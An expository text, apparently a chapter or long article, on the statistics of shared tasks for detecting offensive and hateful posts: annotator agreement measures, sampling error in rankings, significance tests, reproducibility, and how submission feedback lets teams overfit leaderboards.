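Annotators can also disagree because the guidelines are unclear, even when they all use the same definition. Under POLAR's guidelines, annotators should consider the whole message, not individual words, but the guidelines also describe extreme language as the use of words like "always" and "never". Similarly, HASOC's organisers describe the hashtag #chinesevirus as a source of racist tweets, but in one of their published examples of an acceptable post, the writer insists that "ChineseVirus" is the correct name for the pandemic. Better instructions and a round of practice can reduce this kind of disagreement.

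Annotators can still judge the same text differently when the instructions are clear. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 943 Arabic tweets that a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman labelled for sexism under the same guidelines. All three agreed on only 65 per cent of the tweets. More training might have raised that figure, but only by teaching some annotators to set aside their own views.

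Whether organisers should do that depends on what they want the labels for. Wang and colleagues distinguish prescriptive guidelines, which limit annotators' discretion and make disagreement an error, from descriptive ones, which let annotators record their own views and make disagreement informative. HatEval's organisers leaned towards prescription. They added two expert labels to the crowd's label for each tweet and took the majority of the three, so two experts who agreed could overrule the crowd.

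### Percentages and kappas

Organisers report agreement between annotators in several incompatible ways. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Social Media Posts in Marathi* (2022) describes one dataset in the table, a Marathi set labelled at OLID's three levels.

| Data | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OLID, level A, 21 trial tweets | Fleiss' kappa | 0.83 |
| OLID, all three levels together | Share of tweets on which the first two annotators agreed | about 60% |
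| Marathi tweets, three levels | Cohen's kappa | 0.79 |
| HatEval, English, hateful or not | Crowdsourcing platform's "confidence" | 0.83 |
| HASOC 2021, English | Percentage, exact measure unstated | 69% binary, 55% finer |
| HASOC 2021, Hindi | Percentage, exact measure unstated | 72% binary, 68% finer |
| POLAR, Khmer | Fleiss' kappa | 0.83 |
| POLAR, English | Fleiss' kappa | 0.39 |
| POLAR, German | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.10 |

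Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels. The agreement figure is 0.83 for OLID, HatEval and the Khmer dataset, but it means something different in each. OLID's figure comes from five annotators labelling 21 tweets, too few to judge agreement reliably across all 14,100. HatEval's combines agreement with the platform's rating of each worker's reliability. Only the Khmer figure is a chance-corrected coefficient for a large dataset.

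A percentage agreement cannot be compared with a kappa because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which depends on the number of classes and their sizes. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 per cent of posts. If each marks half the posts as offensive, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.80. If each marks 5 per cent as offensive, chance agreement is 90.5 per cent and kappa is just below zero.

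Correcting HASOC's agreement figures for chance changes how its binary and finer tasks compare. The calculation assumes that the figures are raw percentages, that the finer task had four classes including NOT, and that annotators used each class about as often as it appears in the final data. (The printed counts of HOF and NOT in the English test set are evidently swapped, since the three HOF classes add up to the number given for NOT.) For English, kappa is then about 0.32 on the binary task and 0.38 on the finer one, although the reported percentage drops from 69 to 55. For Hindi, kappa is about 0.35 on both. The finer labels were therefore not necessarily less reliable than the binary ones, and their lower percentages may simply reflect the larger number of classes.

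In the German part of POLAR, about 48 per cent of texts are polarised, so an alpha of 0.10 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 55 per cent, the same as in HASOC's finer English task. But with two classes of nearly equal size, annotators guessing at random would agree almost as often.

### Biases that annotators share

Labels can be unfair even when agreement is high, because annotators may share a prejudice or a gap in their knowledge. In 2019, for example, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators of widely used datasets of English tweets were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect.

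Later work suggests some of the causes. Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler (2021), in *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance*, used labels that separate abuse from colloquial swearing and found that crowdworkers tended to overuse the abusive class. Other researchers have linked inexperienced annotators' labels to their stereotypes about social groups. OLID's definition could produce a similar bias even with careful annotators, because it counts any profanity as offensive, including friendly swearing in communities where that is ordinary. HASOC's exception for normal language is better in principle, but it works only if annotators know what is normal for the speaker. Mandl and colleagues mention the risk of bias from unfamiliar language varieties only in passing.

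Annotators' backgrounds matter too. Leonardelli and colleagues include a dataset in which three Muslim immigrants in Britain and a control group of three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants saw hate and the control group did not. Six people cannot represent two populations, but random carelessness would not produce such a one-sided pattern. A majority vote among annotators like the control group would have removed this pattern from the data.

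### Does low agreement limit the score?

A system's score above 69 per cent can be meaningful even if people agree on only 69 per cent of tweets, because systems are scored against a majority label, which can be more reliable than any one annotator.

If each annotator independently has an 80 per cent chance of giving the answer that most people would give, two annotators will agree on 68 per cent of tweets (64 per cent when both give that answer and 4 per cent when neither does). The majority of three annotators will give that answer about 90 per cent of the time, so a system that always gave it would match about 90 per cent of the gold labels, far above the 68 per cent agreement between two annotators.

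But nearly the same agreement can come from a very different dataset. Suppose that 38 per cent of the tweets are obvious and the other 62 per cent divide the public evenly. Two annotators agree on all the obvious tweets and half the others, or 69 per cent in total. The gold label of a divisive tweet depends on who happened to label it, so no system can be expected to match more than 69 per cent of the labels. The limit depends on how disagreement is spread across the tweets, which average agreement does not measure.

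HASOC's 2021 English task was probably closer to the first case. Its best system had a macro F1 of 0.8305. Accuracy in a two-class task is never lower than macro F1, so the system matched at least 83 per cent of the gold labels. That would be very unlikely in the second case, unless the system had learned the habits of particular annotators.

Low agreement between annotators does not consistently go with low system scores across languages. SemEval's overview of POLAR reports that the best systems often exceeded a macro F1 of 0.8, but did much worse in German, Burmese, Italian and Khmer. German and Burmese had the lowest agreement, at 0.10 and 0.13, but Khmer had the highest, at 0.83. Arabic and Spanish also had low agreement, at 0.25 and 0.26, yet are not among the languages listed as weak. Khmer's low scores may be due to its class sizes, since 91 per cent of its texts are polarised and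 the remaining 9 per cent determine half of the macro F1. The organisers suspect that models lack knowledge of local contexts.

The argument is much stronger for individual posts. Leonardelli and colleagues grouped test items by how much the annotators agreed and scored 14 of the best systems on each group. F1 fell sharply as agreement fell. On the most disputed items, the systems' answers differed from the majority label 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for coin tosses. Scores on such items are almost useless for judging a system's quality. Organisers could estimate the limit on scores for a whole test set by having a second panel label it, then scoring the first panel's majority answers as if they were a system's output.

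### Keeping every annotator's answer

Some researchers think it is a mistake to reduce annotators' answers to a majority label. They want datasets to keep every answer and systems to predict how people will disagree. This is the purpose of Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of shared tasks that began at SemEval in 2021. The first edition combined six text and image datasets, of which only the one on humour was clearly subjective. More than 100 groups downloaded the data but very few submitted results, perhaps because the organisers' baselines were too hard to beat.

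The second edition, at SemEval in 2023, dealt entirely with abuse. It used the Brexit and Arabic tweets, 4,050 conversations with chatbots, and 10,753 English tweets on three divisive topics. For each text, a system had to predict a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer. The organisers scored it by cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(label) × log q(label)

Here p is the annotators' share for a label, q is the system's prediction, and lower scores are better. If three of five annotators call a tweet offensive, a prediction of 60 per cent scores 0.67, the best possible result. A prediction of 99 per cent scores 1.85, although it picks the same majority label. Unlike F1, the measure therefore penalises unjustified confidence. However, scores on different datasets are not comparable, because the best possible score depends on how divided the annotators were.

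Thirty teams submitted predictions, and nearly all beat a baseline that always gave the most common label. Their ranking by cross-entropy was fairly similar to their ranking by F1, though one team that had ignored disagreement in training fell six places. Systems that used information about the annotators or extra layers of labels generally did better. None of the seven best teams wrote a paper, so it is hard to say more about what worked.

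The third edition was held at NLPerspectives, a workshop on annotators' differing perspectives. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) replaced the abuse datasets with four on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. It also replaced cross-entropy with measures of distance. For irony it used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. If annotators split 60 to 40 and a system predicts 80 to 20, the distance is 0.4. A second task required systems to predict each annotator's answer.

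Fifteen teams took part, and the team Opt-ICL came first in both tasks. It trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then showed it examples of each annotator's earlier answers. On irony, its predictions had an average distance of 0.422 from the real shares, against 0.518 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution. Predicting individual annotators' answers was harder. Opt-ICL got 28.9 per cent of the irony labels wrong, against 31.6 per cent for a baseline that always gave the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Systems did far better on the two datasets with only four annotators, who had also explained their answers.

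Opt-ICL benefited greatly from the annotators' earlier answers and almost not at all from their demographic details, though another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. Earlier answers are available only for known annotators, and everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not test predictions for new people, which a platform with millions of users would need.

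Soft labels also depend on whom the organisers recruit. In the 2023 data, the organisers chose the majority label at random when annotators split evenly. A conventional score would therefore depend on chance for the Brexit tweets that all three Muslim immigrants called hateful and all three annotators in the control group did not. The soft label is more informative because it records the even split. But if the organisers had recruited one Muslim immigrant and five people who shared the control group's view, it would have recorded that 17 per cent of annotators saw hate, instead of 50.

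## What a difference in rank means

NULI won sub-task A of OffensEval 2019 with a macro F1 of 0.829. The team used BERT, a pretrained language model that Google had released a few months earlier, with its default settings and trained it for two passes through the data. The runner-up scored 0.815, and the scores from second to sixth place differed by less than 0.01. The tenth team scored 0.798, just below the neural-network baseline from Zampieri and colleagues.

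NULI's answers matched the labels best on these 860 tweets. Calling NULI's system better usually means that it would also score higher on other tweets collected and labelled in the same way. A ranking gives some evidence of that, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the gap, the number of test items and the number of competitors.

### Sampling error on 860 tweets

The test tweets are a sample of the many that the organisers could have collected. A system that would get 85 per cent of all such tweets right will do a little better on some samples and a little worse on others. The standard error gives the typical size of these swings. For an accuracy p measured on n tweets:

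standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 860) ≈ 0.012

The standard error is 1.2 points. In about 95 samples out of 100, the system's measured accuracy will fall within two standard errors of its true value of 85 per cent, or between roughly 82.6 and 87.4 per cent.

Macro F1 varies more than accuracy because half of it depends on the 240 offensive tweets. For the invented system described earlier, which scored 0.79, the standard error is about 1.6 points of macro F1. If NULI's was similar, its true score could plausibly be between 0.80 and 0.86, which includes the scores of the next eight teams. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tweets, so the organisers would have had to label about 8,500 test tweets to reduce it to half a point.

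### Comparing two systems on the same tweets

Overlapping ranges do not prove that two systems are equally good. Both systems classified the same 860 tweets, so an unusually hard batch would have lowered both scores without changing the gap between them much. A paired test takes advantage of this by using only the tweets that one system got right and the other got wrong.

McNemar's test is the simplest. Let b be the number of tweets that only the first system got right, and c the number that only the second got right:

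McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two systems are equally accurate, the statistic will exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose one system leads by 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, or 12 tweets out of 860. If the systems differ on 30 tweets, 21 in favour of the first and 9 in favour of the second, the statistic is 4.8 and the lead is statistically significant. If they differ on 60 tweets, split 36 to 24, the statistic is 2.4 and the lead could easily be luck. The same gap in score can therefore be good or weak evidence, and readers cannot tell which from a ranking alone.

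A paired comparison can detect much smaller differences than an unpaired one. Two systems with 85 per cent accuracy and unrelated errors would need to be about 3.4 points apart to pass the test. If they differed on only 60 tweets, 1.8 points would be enough.

McNemar's test works on right and wrong answers, so it suits accuracy but not macro F1. For other measures, researchers use the paired bootstrap, which *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (Bestgen, 2022) describes step by step. A computer draws a new test set of the same size at random from the original one, so that some tweets appear more than once and others not at all. It scores both systems on the new set, records the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the data do not show which system is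 better.

Nava-Muñoz, Graff Guerrero and Escalante (2023), in *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme*, applied both approaches to MeOffendEs, a 2021 shared task on offensive tweets in Mexican Spanish. Ten systems had labelled 2,182 tweets, 600 of them offensive, and the measure was F1 for the offensive class. The system with the highest score, NLPCIC, had 0.715, and the fifth, UMUTeam, had 0.671. Their separate intervals overlapped (0.686 to 0.744 and 0.639 to 0.701), but the interval for the difference ran from 0.016 to 0.074, so NLPCIC was very probably better. The same method could not separate NLPCIC from the second system, at 0.703. (NLPCIC had in fact submitted its run after the competition ended.)

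The third system, at 0.685, was borderline. The interval for its difference from NLPCIC just included zero. The difference was significant in a one-sided test, which checks only whether the leader is better (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test would give p = 0.058 and a tie. Neither result deserves much weight.

### When the rare class is very small

When one class is rare, the total number of test items can make scores look more reliable than they are. In sub-task B of OffensEval 2019, systems separated targeted from untargeted offence in 240 tweets, of which only 27 were untargeted. The winner, jhan014, scored 0.755 and the runner-up 0.739.

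*jhan014 at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Han, Wu and Liu, 2019) describes the winning method, which uses a dictionary of offensive words and gives them more weight when they occur with a user name, a hashtag or another offensive word. For sub-task B, the team adapted the dictionary and the list of target words. The system found 11 of the 27 untargeted tweets and mislabelled two of the 213 targeted ones. If it had found one fewer untargeted tweet, its score would have been about 0.02 lower, at 0.735, and the team would have come second.

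The system found 11 of the 27 untargeted offensive tweets, or 41 per cent, but with so few tweets its true rate could plausibly be anything from 25 to 59 per cent. Randomness in the method may also have affected the ranking. For offensiveness, Han and colleagues describe using a weighted random draw to label a tweet whose total falls between two thresholds. If the team kept that step for sub-task B, running the same program again could have changed the winner.

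In sub-task A, jhan014 ranked 76th. The team tried its word-based method there too, along with a neural network. The word-based method had the higher accuracy, 79 per cent against 74, but the network had the higher macro F1, 0.690 against 0.676, so the order of two systems on identical tweets can depend on the measure. A team's rank in one sub-task was also no guide to its rank in the other. UM-IU@LING came third in sub-task A and last in sub-task B, where its score of 0.121 was close to the 0.10 for calling every tweet untargeted. Such a low score looks more like the result of a mistake in the file than a failure of the method.

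The Danish test set of 2020 had a similar weakness. Only 41 of its 329 comments were offensive, so each one a system found or missed changed its recall by 2.4 points. For a system with a true recall of 70 per cent, the measured recall would have had a standard error of about seven points. The English test set that year had 1,090 offensive tweets, so a difference of a few points was much less likely to be due to chance than in Danish.

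### The luckiest of 104 systems

A test comparing two systems assumes that they were chosen before their scores were known. The winner of a competition is chosen because of its score, so luck is more likely to have played a part. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, illustrate this with programs that guess the results of 20 coin tosses. A single program has a 0.02 per cent chance of getting at least 18 right. Among 1,000 independent programs, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will do so. If one does, its owner may believe that it can predict coin tosses.

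The calculation rests on a simple rule. If m systems are equally good and make independent errors, then:

P(best score ≤ x) = P(one system's score ≤ x)^m

Suppose that all 104 teams in sub-task A had entered systems with a true accuracy of 85 per cent. Each system would have a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one would do so is 91 per cent. On average, the best system would score about 88.1 per cent, or 2.5 standard errors above its true accuracy, and the worst would score about 81.9 per cent. The ranking would therefore span about six points even though all the systems were equally accurate.

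Real systems do not make independent errors. They learn from the same training tweets, often start from the same pretrained model, and tend to fail on the same difficult cases. If every pair of systems has a correlation r between their errors, part of each system's luck is common to all of them and cannot put one ahead of another. Only the remainder can, and it shrinks in proportion to √(1 − r):

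expected best accuracy ≈ true accuracy + 2.5 × standard error × √(1 − r)

Møllersen and Holsbø estimate the correlation r at 0.36 for leading image classifiers, from how often those systems give the same answer. At that correlation, the best of the 104 equal systems would score about 87.5 per cent instead of 88.1, and at 0.8 it would score 86.4. Seven of the top ten teams in sub-task A used BERT, so their errors probably overlapped a good deal. Møllersen and Holsbø suggest that luck inflates the best score less in mature fields because most teams there use variants of one model.

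However, correlation between systems can make the winning score less precise. In a simulation of 1,000 equal classifiers with a true accuracy of 0.90 on 3,000 items, correlation lowered the average best score from 0.917 to 0.914 but nearly doubled its standard deviation. This is because an easy test set raises the scores of correlated systems together.

The OffensEval teams varied in quality, with scores from 0.171 to 0.829. A team at 0.60 had no realistic chance of winning by luck, so the contest was among the teams near the top. If ten of those systems had been equally good, with a standard error of 1.6 points and a correlation of 0.36, the top scorer would have beaten the second by about 0.7 points on average. NULI's lead was twice that. NULI is a reasonable guess for the best system of 2019, but its score alone does not come close to proving it.

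A winning team should expect to do somewhat worse on new tweets even if it never tuned its system to the test set, and repeated submissions can add to the drop. A lucky winner can also hide real progress. In the simulation with independent errors, Møllersen and Holsbø added a newcomer whose true accuracy was about one point higher than everyone else's. It had only a 10 per cent chance of matching the best score expected from the other 1,000.

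### How close the scores were in 2020 and 2021

The English scores for sub-task A were much higher in 2020 than in 2019, because of the data, and much closer together. UHH-LT won with 0.9204, ahead of Galileo with 0.9198, a difference of about two tweets in a test set of 3,897. Scores from second to 16th place spanned 0.8 points, from 0.9198 to 0.9119, and 59th place was less than two points behind first.

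The larger test set reduced the standard error of macro F1 to about half a point. A paired test might therefore distinguish the second team from the 16th if their errors overlap enough, but it could hardly distinguish teams with adjacent ranks. A team that moved from 16th place to fifth would have gained 0.4 points, less than one standard error. In 2019 the same move would have required a gain of more than one point.

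Zampieri and colleagues write that the teams from second to 16th place were within one point "in the third decimal place", which would be 0.001, but their table shows a span of 0.008. Mandl and colleagues similarly put the difference among the top six Hindi systems at HASOC 2021 at less than 0.001, but the table shows 0.010. Both slips make the scores look closer than they were, though the scores were still close enough for the order to be doubtful.

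The English task of HASOC 2021 had 56 teams and 1,281 test tweets. Mandl and colleagues report that the standard deviation of scores was 0.063 across all teams and 0.010 among the top ten. The standard error of a single score on a test set of that size is also about 0.010, so sampling error was large enough to reshuffle the top ten. The 11 teams from fifth to 15th place were within 0.005 of one another. Sampling error mattered very little across the whole field, where it accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in scores.

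Some first places are well supported. In the Marathi task of the same year, the winner led by 3.4 points on 625 tweets. If its lead in accuracy was about the same, it classified about 21 more tweets correctly than the runner-up. McNemar's test would find that difference significant unless the two systems disagreed on more than about 115 tweets, which is very unlikely for systems that made so few errors.

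### Retraining and rebuilding a system

All these tests treat a system's predictions as fixed. But a neural network usually starts from partly random values and sees its training examples in random order, and both depend on a number called the seed. Training the same network on the same data with a different seed gives slightly different predictions, so the score of a single submitted run is one of several the same system could have received. Bootstrapping the test tweets does not measure how much those scores vary.

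Bestgen shows how a seed can change a conclusion. He reran a published experiment on a system that rates the strength of emotions in tweets, removing one component at a time to see whether the system got worse. He repeated the experiment with 20 seeds, each of which also split the data differently for training and testing. For tweets expressing joy, three of the six comparisons were significant with every seed. The other three were significant with only three to seven of the seeds, so a researcher using one seed could have reported either result. The differences in those three comparisons were at most 0.018. NULI won OffensEval by less than that, although OffensEval used F1 and Bestgen's experiment used a correlation.

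Seeds may not be the largest source of variation. Møllersen and Holsbø cite earlier experiments in which the choice of data and training settings mattered more than a network's random starting values. Teams can also reduce the effect of seeds by averaging several trained models, as UHH-LT did in 2020 with models of different sizes. Averaging makes the score more stable, but it is then harder to tell whether a team won because it had a better model or because it combined more models.

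Much larger differences can appear when another team tries to rebuild a system. *Stop PropagHate at SemEval-2019 Tasks 5 and 6* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Nunes, 2019) describes entries to OffensEval and HatEval that used a reconstruction of a well-known 2017 hate speech classifier, whose creators had reported an F1 of 0.93. The published code contained a serious error, left out the best version of the classifier and did not specify the versions of all the software it needed.

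The 2017 experiment used ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. The model must start afresh each time, but in the published code it did not, so from the second round onwards it was tested on tweets it had already learned from. When Fortuna and colleagues ran the code, F1 rose from 0.76 in the first round to 0.92 in the ninth. Their corrected version scored 0.72 in cross-validation and 0.78 on tweets they had kept apart. The error does not explain all of the drop from 0.93, because Fortuna and colleagues also merged the original racism and sexism classes into one. The original researchers later told them that the public code was not the final version.

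For the rebuilt system, rank was a steadier guide to quality than score. The system scored 0.74 in OffensEval and came 44th, near the middle of the field. In HatEval it scored only 0.45 but again finished near the middle, 35th of 67. Fortuna and colleagues had expected a much better result in HatEval, because their own tests on the training data had given about 0.68. However, even the winner scored only 0.65, which suggests that the test tweets were hard for everyone.

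Such trouble is common. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) compared 513 published scores with those researchers got when they tried to repeat the work under the same conditions. Only 14 per cent matched exactly. Of the others, 59 per cent were lower than the original, and about a quarter differed from it by more than 5 per cent. A shared task at least protects its official scores from errors like the one in the 2017 code, because the organisers do the scoring.

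### What rankings can separate

Rankings still have some value. Defenders of shared tasks can fairly reply that the broad groups in a table are real, even though nobody should read it place by place. One study that Belz and colleagues reviewed supports them. Researchers rebuilt six systems from a SemEval 2018 task on understanding arguments. Five of the scores changed, by up to about 0.04, but the ranking stayed the same.

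In *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions*, Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante (2024) applied the paired bootstrap to eight competitions, most of them in Spanish, and counted the pairs of systems whose scores did not differ significantly. The table gives their results for the tasks on abuse. Some comparisons will look significant by chance, so the Bonferroni correction makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of comparisons.

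| Task | Systems | Test items | Tied with the winner | Tied after Bonferroni correction | Pairs not separated, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, English and Spanish (EXIST 2021) | 31 | 4,368 | 4 | 9 | 81 of 465 (17%) |
| Sexism, English, top ten only (EXIST 2021) | 10 | 2,208 | 5 | 9 | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| Toxic comments (DETOXIS 2021) | 31 | 891 | 0 | 3 | 80 of 465 (17%) |
| Offensive tweets (MeOffendEs 2021) | 10 | 2,182 | 1 | 2 | 7 of 45 (16%) |
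| Aggressive tweets (MEX-A3T 2019) | 25 | 3,156 | 3 | 7 | 70 of 300 (23%) |

When all the systems in a task were compared, the test found a difference between about four pairs in five, but it found hardly any differences among the ten best systems for sexism in English. The DETOXIS winner's lead was large enough to distinguish it from the other systems with only 891 comments, except under the strictest correction. A tie in this table means only that the data were not enough to show a difference, and some of the ties would disappear with more test items.

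Differences between families of methods are often too large for all these sources of error to explain. In OffensEval 2019, the organisers' support vector machine scored 0.690, 14 points below NULI. Pedersen (2019) reports in *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* that his best system for detecting offensive tweets was a list of forbidden words. His team came 57th, about ten points behind the winner. Chance could not plausibly account for gaps that large on a test set of 860 tweets.

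The boundary between BERT and earlier neural networks was much less clear. Seven of the top ten teams used BERT, which is a strong result, but it would mean less if many other teams had also used BERT and finished in the middle of the table. The organisers' convolutional network, at 0.800, would have taken tenth place, and MIDAS, which combined older kinds of network, finished among the top six. The other six BERT teams in the top ten were at least 1.4 points behind NULI, so using BERT cannot explain NULI's lead over them.

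A stable ranking can also measure the wrong thing. The organisers of the 2018 argument task had unintentionally left clues to the right answers in their data. When the researchers ran the six rebuilt systems on a corrected version, the scores fell sharply. The original ranking was perfectly reproducible, but it partly reflected how well each system exploited the clues.

### Publishing ties and confidence intervals

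Some organisers already publish more than a list of scores. WMT, the annual machine-translation competition, uses human judgements to group systems into clusters, and systems in the same cluster share a range of ranks. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) found similar blocks of systems when it calculated confidence intervals for WMT's English–German results. The top four systems were clearly ahead of the others, but adjacent systems were harder to separate. In 2025, the organisers of LeWiDi, the series on annotator disagreement, tested whether each team's lead over the baseline was significant.

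OffensEval and HASOC ranked their teams by score alone. Adding confidence intervals would have taken the organisers little work, since they already had the predictions and gold labels needed for a paired bootstrap. Nava-Muñoz and colleagues have released a free program, CompStats, that does the calculation for any measure and plots the intervals. Bestgen suggests that platforms such as CodaLab could run this calculation by default. With intervals, the MeOffendEs table would have shown two or three systems in joint first place.

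Nava-Muñoz and colleagues want organisers to present results with significance tests, corrected for the number of comparisons. Bestgen prefers intervals without a correction, because a significant result doesn't show how large the difference is. With enough test items, even a trivial difference will be significant. An interval from 0.1 to 0.3 points would show that one system is better, but by too little to matter to most users. A correction is sensible for deciding who won, since the leader is compared with every other team. The interval is more helpful for choosing a system to use, and a buyer may well prefer the cheaper of two systems when the data don't show which is better.

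Later researchers can compare their own system with a published score, but unlike the organisers, they don't have the earlier system's answers, which they need to run a paired test. Bestgen therefore recommends that researchers publish their predictions for every test item. For OffensEval 2019, each team would have published a file of 860 labels.

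## Overfitting to a leaderboard

Luck makes a winning score a little too high even if every team submits one run and sees no results until the end. Feedback can raise it further, because a team that sees its test score, changes its system and tries again will gradually fit the system to the test texts. Researchers call this overfitting, but they also use the word for three other problems.

| Problem | How it arises | Typical sign |
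|---|---|---|
| Memorising training data | A model learns individual training texts instead of patterns that hold for other texts | Much better scores on training texts than on texts held back |
| Tuning to a leaderboard | A team picks among versions of its system by their scores on the same hidden labels | Scores fall on test items that never provided feedback |
| Reusing a public test set | For years, many groups keep and publish whatever improves the score on one test set | Newer systems lose more than older ones on a fresh test set |
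| Contamination | A language model's training data include the test texts or their labels | The model can complete test items from memory, or does better on old items than on equally hard new ones |

The hate speech classifier that Fortuna and colleagues rebuilt is an example of memorising, because its faulty code tested it on tweets from its training data. A shared task guards well against this error, since the test texts are normally new to the model, but less well against leaderboard tuning, because every score a team receives reveals some information about the hidden labels.

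### How random guesses climb a leaderboard

A team can exploit that information without reading a single text. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack of this kind. A slightly stronger version has three steps:

1. Fill in k answer sheets by tossing a coin for each of the n test items, and submit them all.
2. Reverse every answer on any sheet that scores below half, so that a sheet with 47 per cent right becomes one with 53 per cent right.
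3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the k sheets now give.

The accuracy of a random sheet averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. After the second step, the expected accuracy of a sheet is therefore:

1/2 + 0.8 × 0.5/√n = 1/2 + 0.4/√n

With 160 items, that is 53.2 per cent. The third step turns many small advantages into a large one. On any given item, the sheets cast k independent votes, each with this slightly better than even chance of being right. The number of correct votes averages k/2 + 0.4k/√n, with a standard deviation of about 0.5√k. The average thus exceeds the k/2 votes needed for a majority by 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations, which gives:

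expected leaderboard accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. Accuracy on new items stays at one half, because nobody has compared the coin tosses for those items with any labels.

The derivation assumes that the coin tosses are independent, that n and k are large enough for the normal approximation, and that the leaderboard shows accuracy precisely enough to tell whether an answer sheet scores above or below one half. The formula is usually stated for balanced classes. It also holds for unbalanced classes, but one half is then no longer a sensible baseline, because always giving the more common answer would score higher than tossing a coin.

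Blum and Hardt throw away the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, so their version needs about twice as many submissions for the same effect. They prove that its gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. That score kept improving with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

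### Submission limits at POLAR

The formula shows how much a submission limit protects against overfitting. POLAR had very different limits in its two phases. SemEval's overview gives a limit of five submissions for the test phase, although the task's participation page had announced three. The table treats each limit as if teams guessed at random and were scored on accuracy.

| Setting | Submissions | Items | Guesser's expected accuracy |
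|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR, English, development, at the limit | 999 | 160 | 98% |
| POLAR, English, development, at the average rate of use | 11 | 160 | 58% |
| POLAR, English, test phase, if scores had been visible | 5 | 1,452 | 52% |
| HASOC 2021, English | 5 | 1,281 | 52% |
| HASOC 2021, Marathi | 5 | 625 | 53% |

A guesser who used all 999 development submissions would get about 156 of the 160 English items right. A team could find every label with only 161 submissions by submitting one set of answers, then changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell. This would also work with macro F1, which POLAR used instead of accuracy, because correcting an answer raises macro F1.

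A limit of 999 submissions on 160 items is therefore too high to prevent overfitting. The development scores did not count towards the official ranking, but they could lead teams to overestimate their own models. If a team compares about 100 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 85 per cent and with errors correlated at 0.9, the formula for the highest score among many systems puts the best version's development score about 2.2 points too high on average. With 1,452 items, the excess would be about 0.7 points. Most participants stayed far below the limit. In the task's first competition, 533 participants made 5,764 submissions, or about 11 each.

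The leaderboard was closed during the test phase, so a team got no feedback on its first four runs. Even with feedback, a team that guessed would have gained only about two points. A team with a real system would probably have gained less, because its five runs would have given mostly the same answers.

SemEval asks for leaderboards to stay hidden until the evaluation is over, as the organiser Sasha Spala explained in *Questions regarding the Leaderboard for Subtasks 1 & 2* (2020), a discussion among participants in another SemEval task. Hiding the scores works better than any limit on the number of runs. The main drawback is that a team may not discover a mistake in its file until it is too late to fix.

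### What HASOC did in 2020

HASOC 2020 may have ranked its teams on too few tweets. According to the competition page of HASOC (2020), the final leaderboard "is calculated with approximately 15% of the private test data". The private English test set had 813 tweets, so 15% would be about 122. With that many tweets, a score near one half would have a standard error of 4.5 percentage points.

The note is probably badly worded. Mandl and colleagues list 3,708 English tweets for training, 814 for scoring teams during the contest and 813 for the final results. Those 813 are 15 per cent of all 5,335, and the final German and Hindi sets are also about 15 per cent of their collections. The organisers apparently set aside 15 per cent of the data as a private test set and used all of it.

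The organisers released the 814 tweets for use during the contest as test data with the labels attached. In *Should test data have labels on them?* (MRPMOHIBUR, 2020), a participant asked what was left to predict, and another pointed out that anyone could copy the labels and score 100 per cent. A week later, an organiser confirmed in *Clarification of Test data* (gautamshahi, 2020) that the labels were there on purpose and that private data would decide the final score.

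Teams uploaded their code along with their predictions, and the organisers promised to run it on the private tweets after the deadline. This resembles TIRA's software submission and is a good defence against leaderboard tuning, because teams could learn nothing about the private tweets' labels by tuning to the 814 tweets.

It is less clear what feedback the organisers themselves provided. Mandl and colleagues suggest that the leaderboard helped some Hindi teams improve. But in *Test Data Release* (2020), an organiser told participants that the leaderboard was private and that scores would come by email. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the teams had the labels and could score their own systems.

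Teams could still improve their chance of a lucky score by submitting more entries, because the organisers promised to test every entry and count the best (reply to heidy, 2020, *Isn't it all the submission code you will test?*). If a team entered eight equally good systems with unrelated errors, the best would score about 2.5 points too high on average. The top 30 teams in the English binary task were all within 2.6 points of each other. In practice, the advantage seems to have been small. The top three teams had one entry each, and the only team with eight came 18th.

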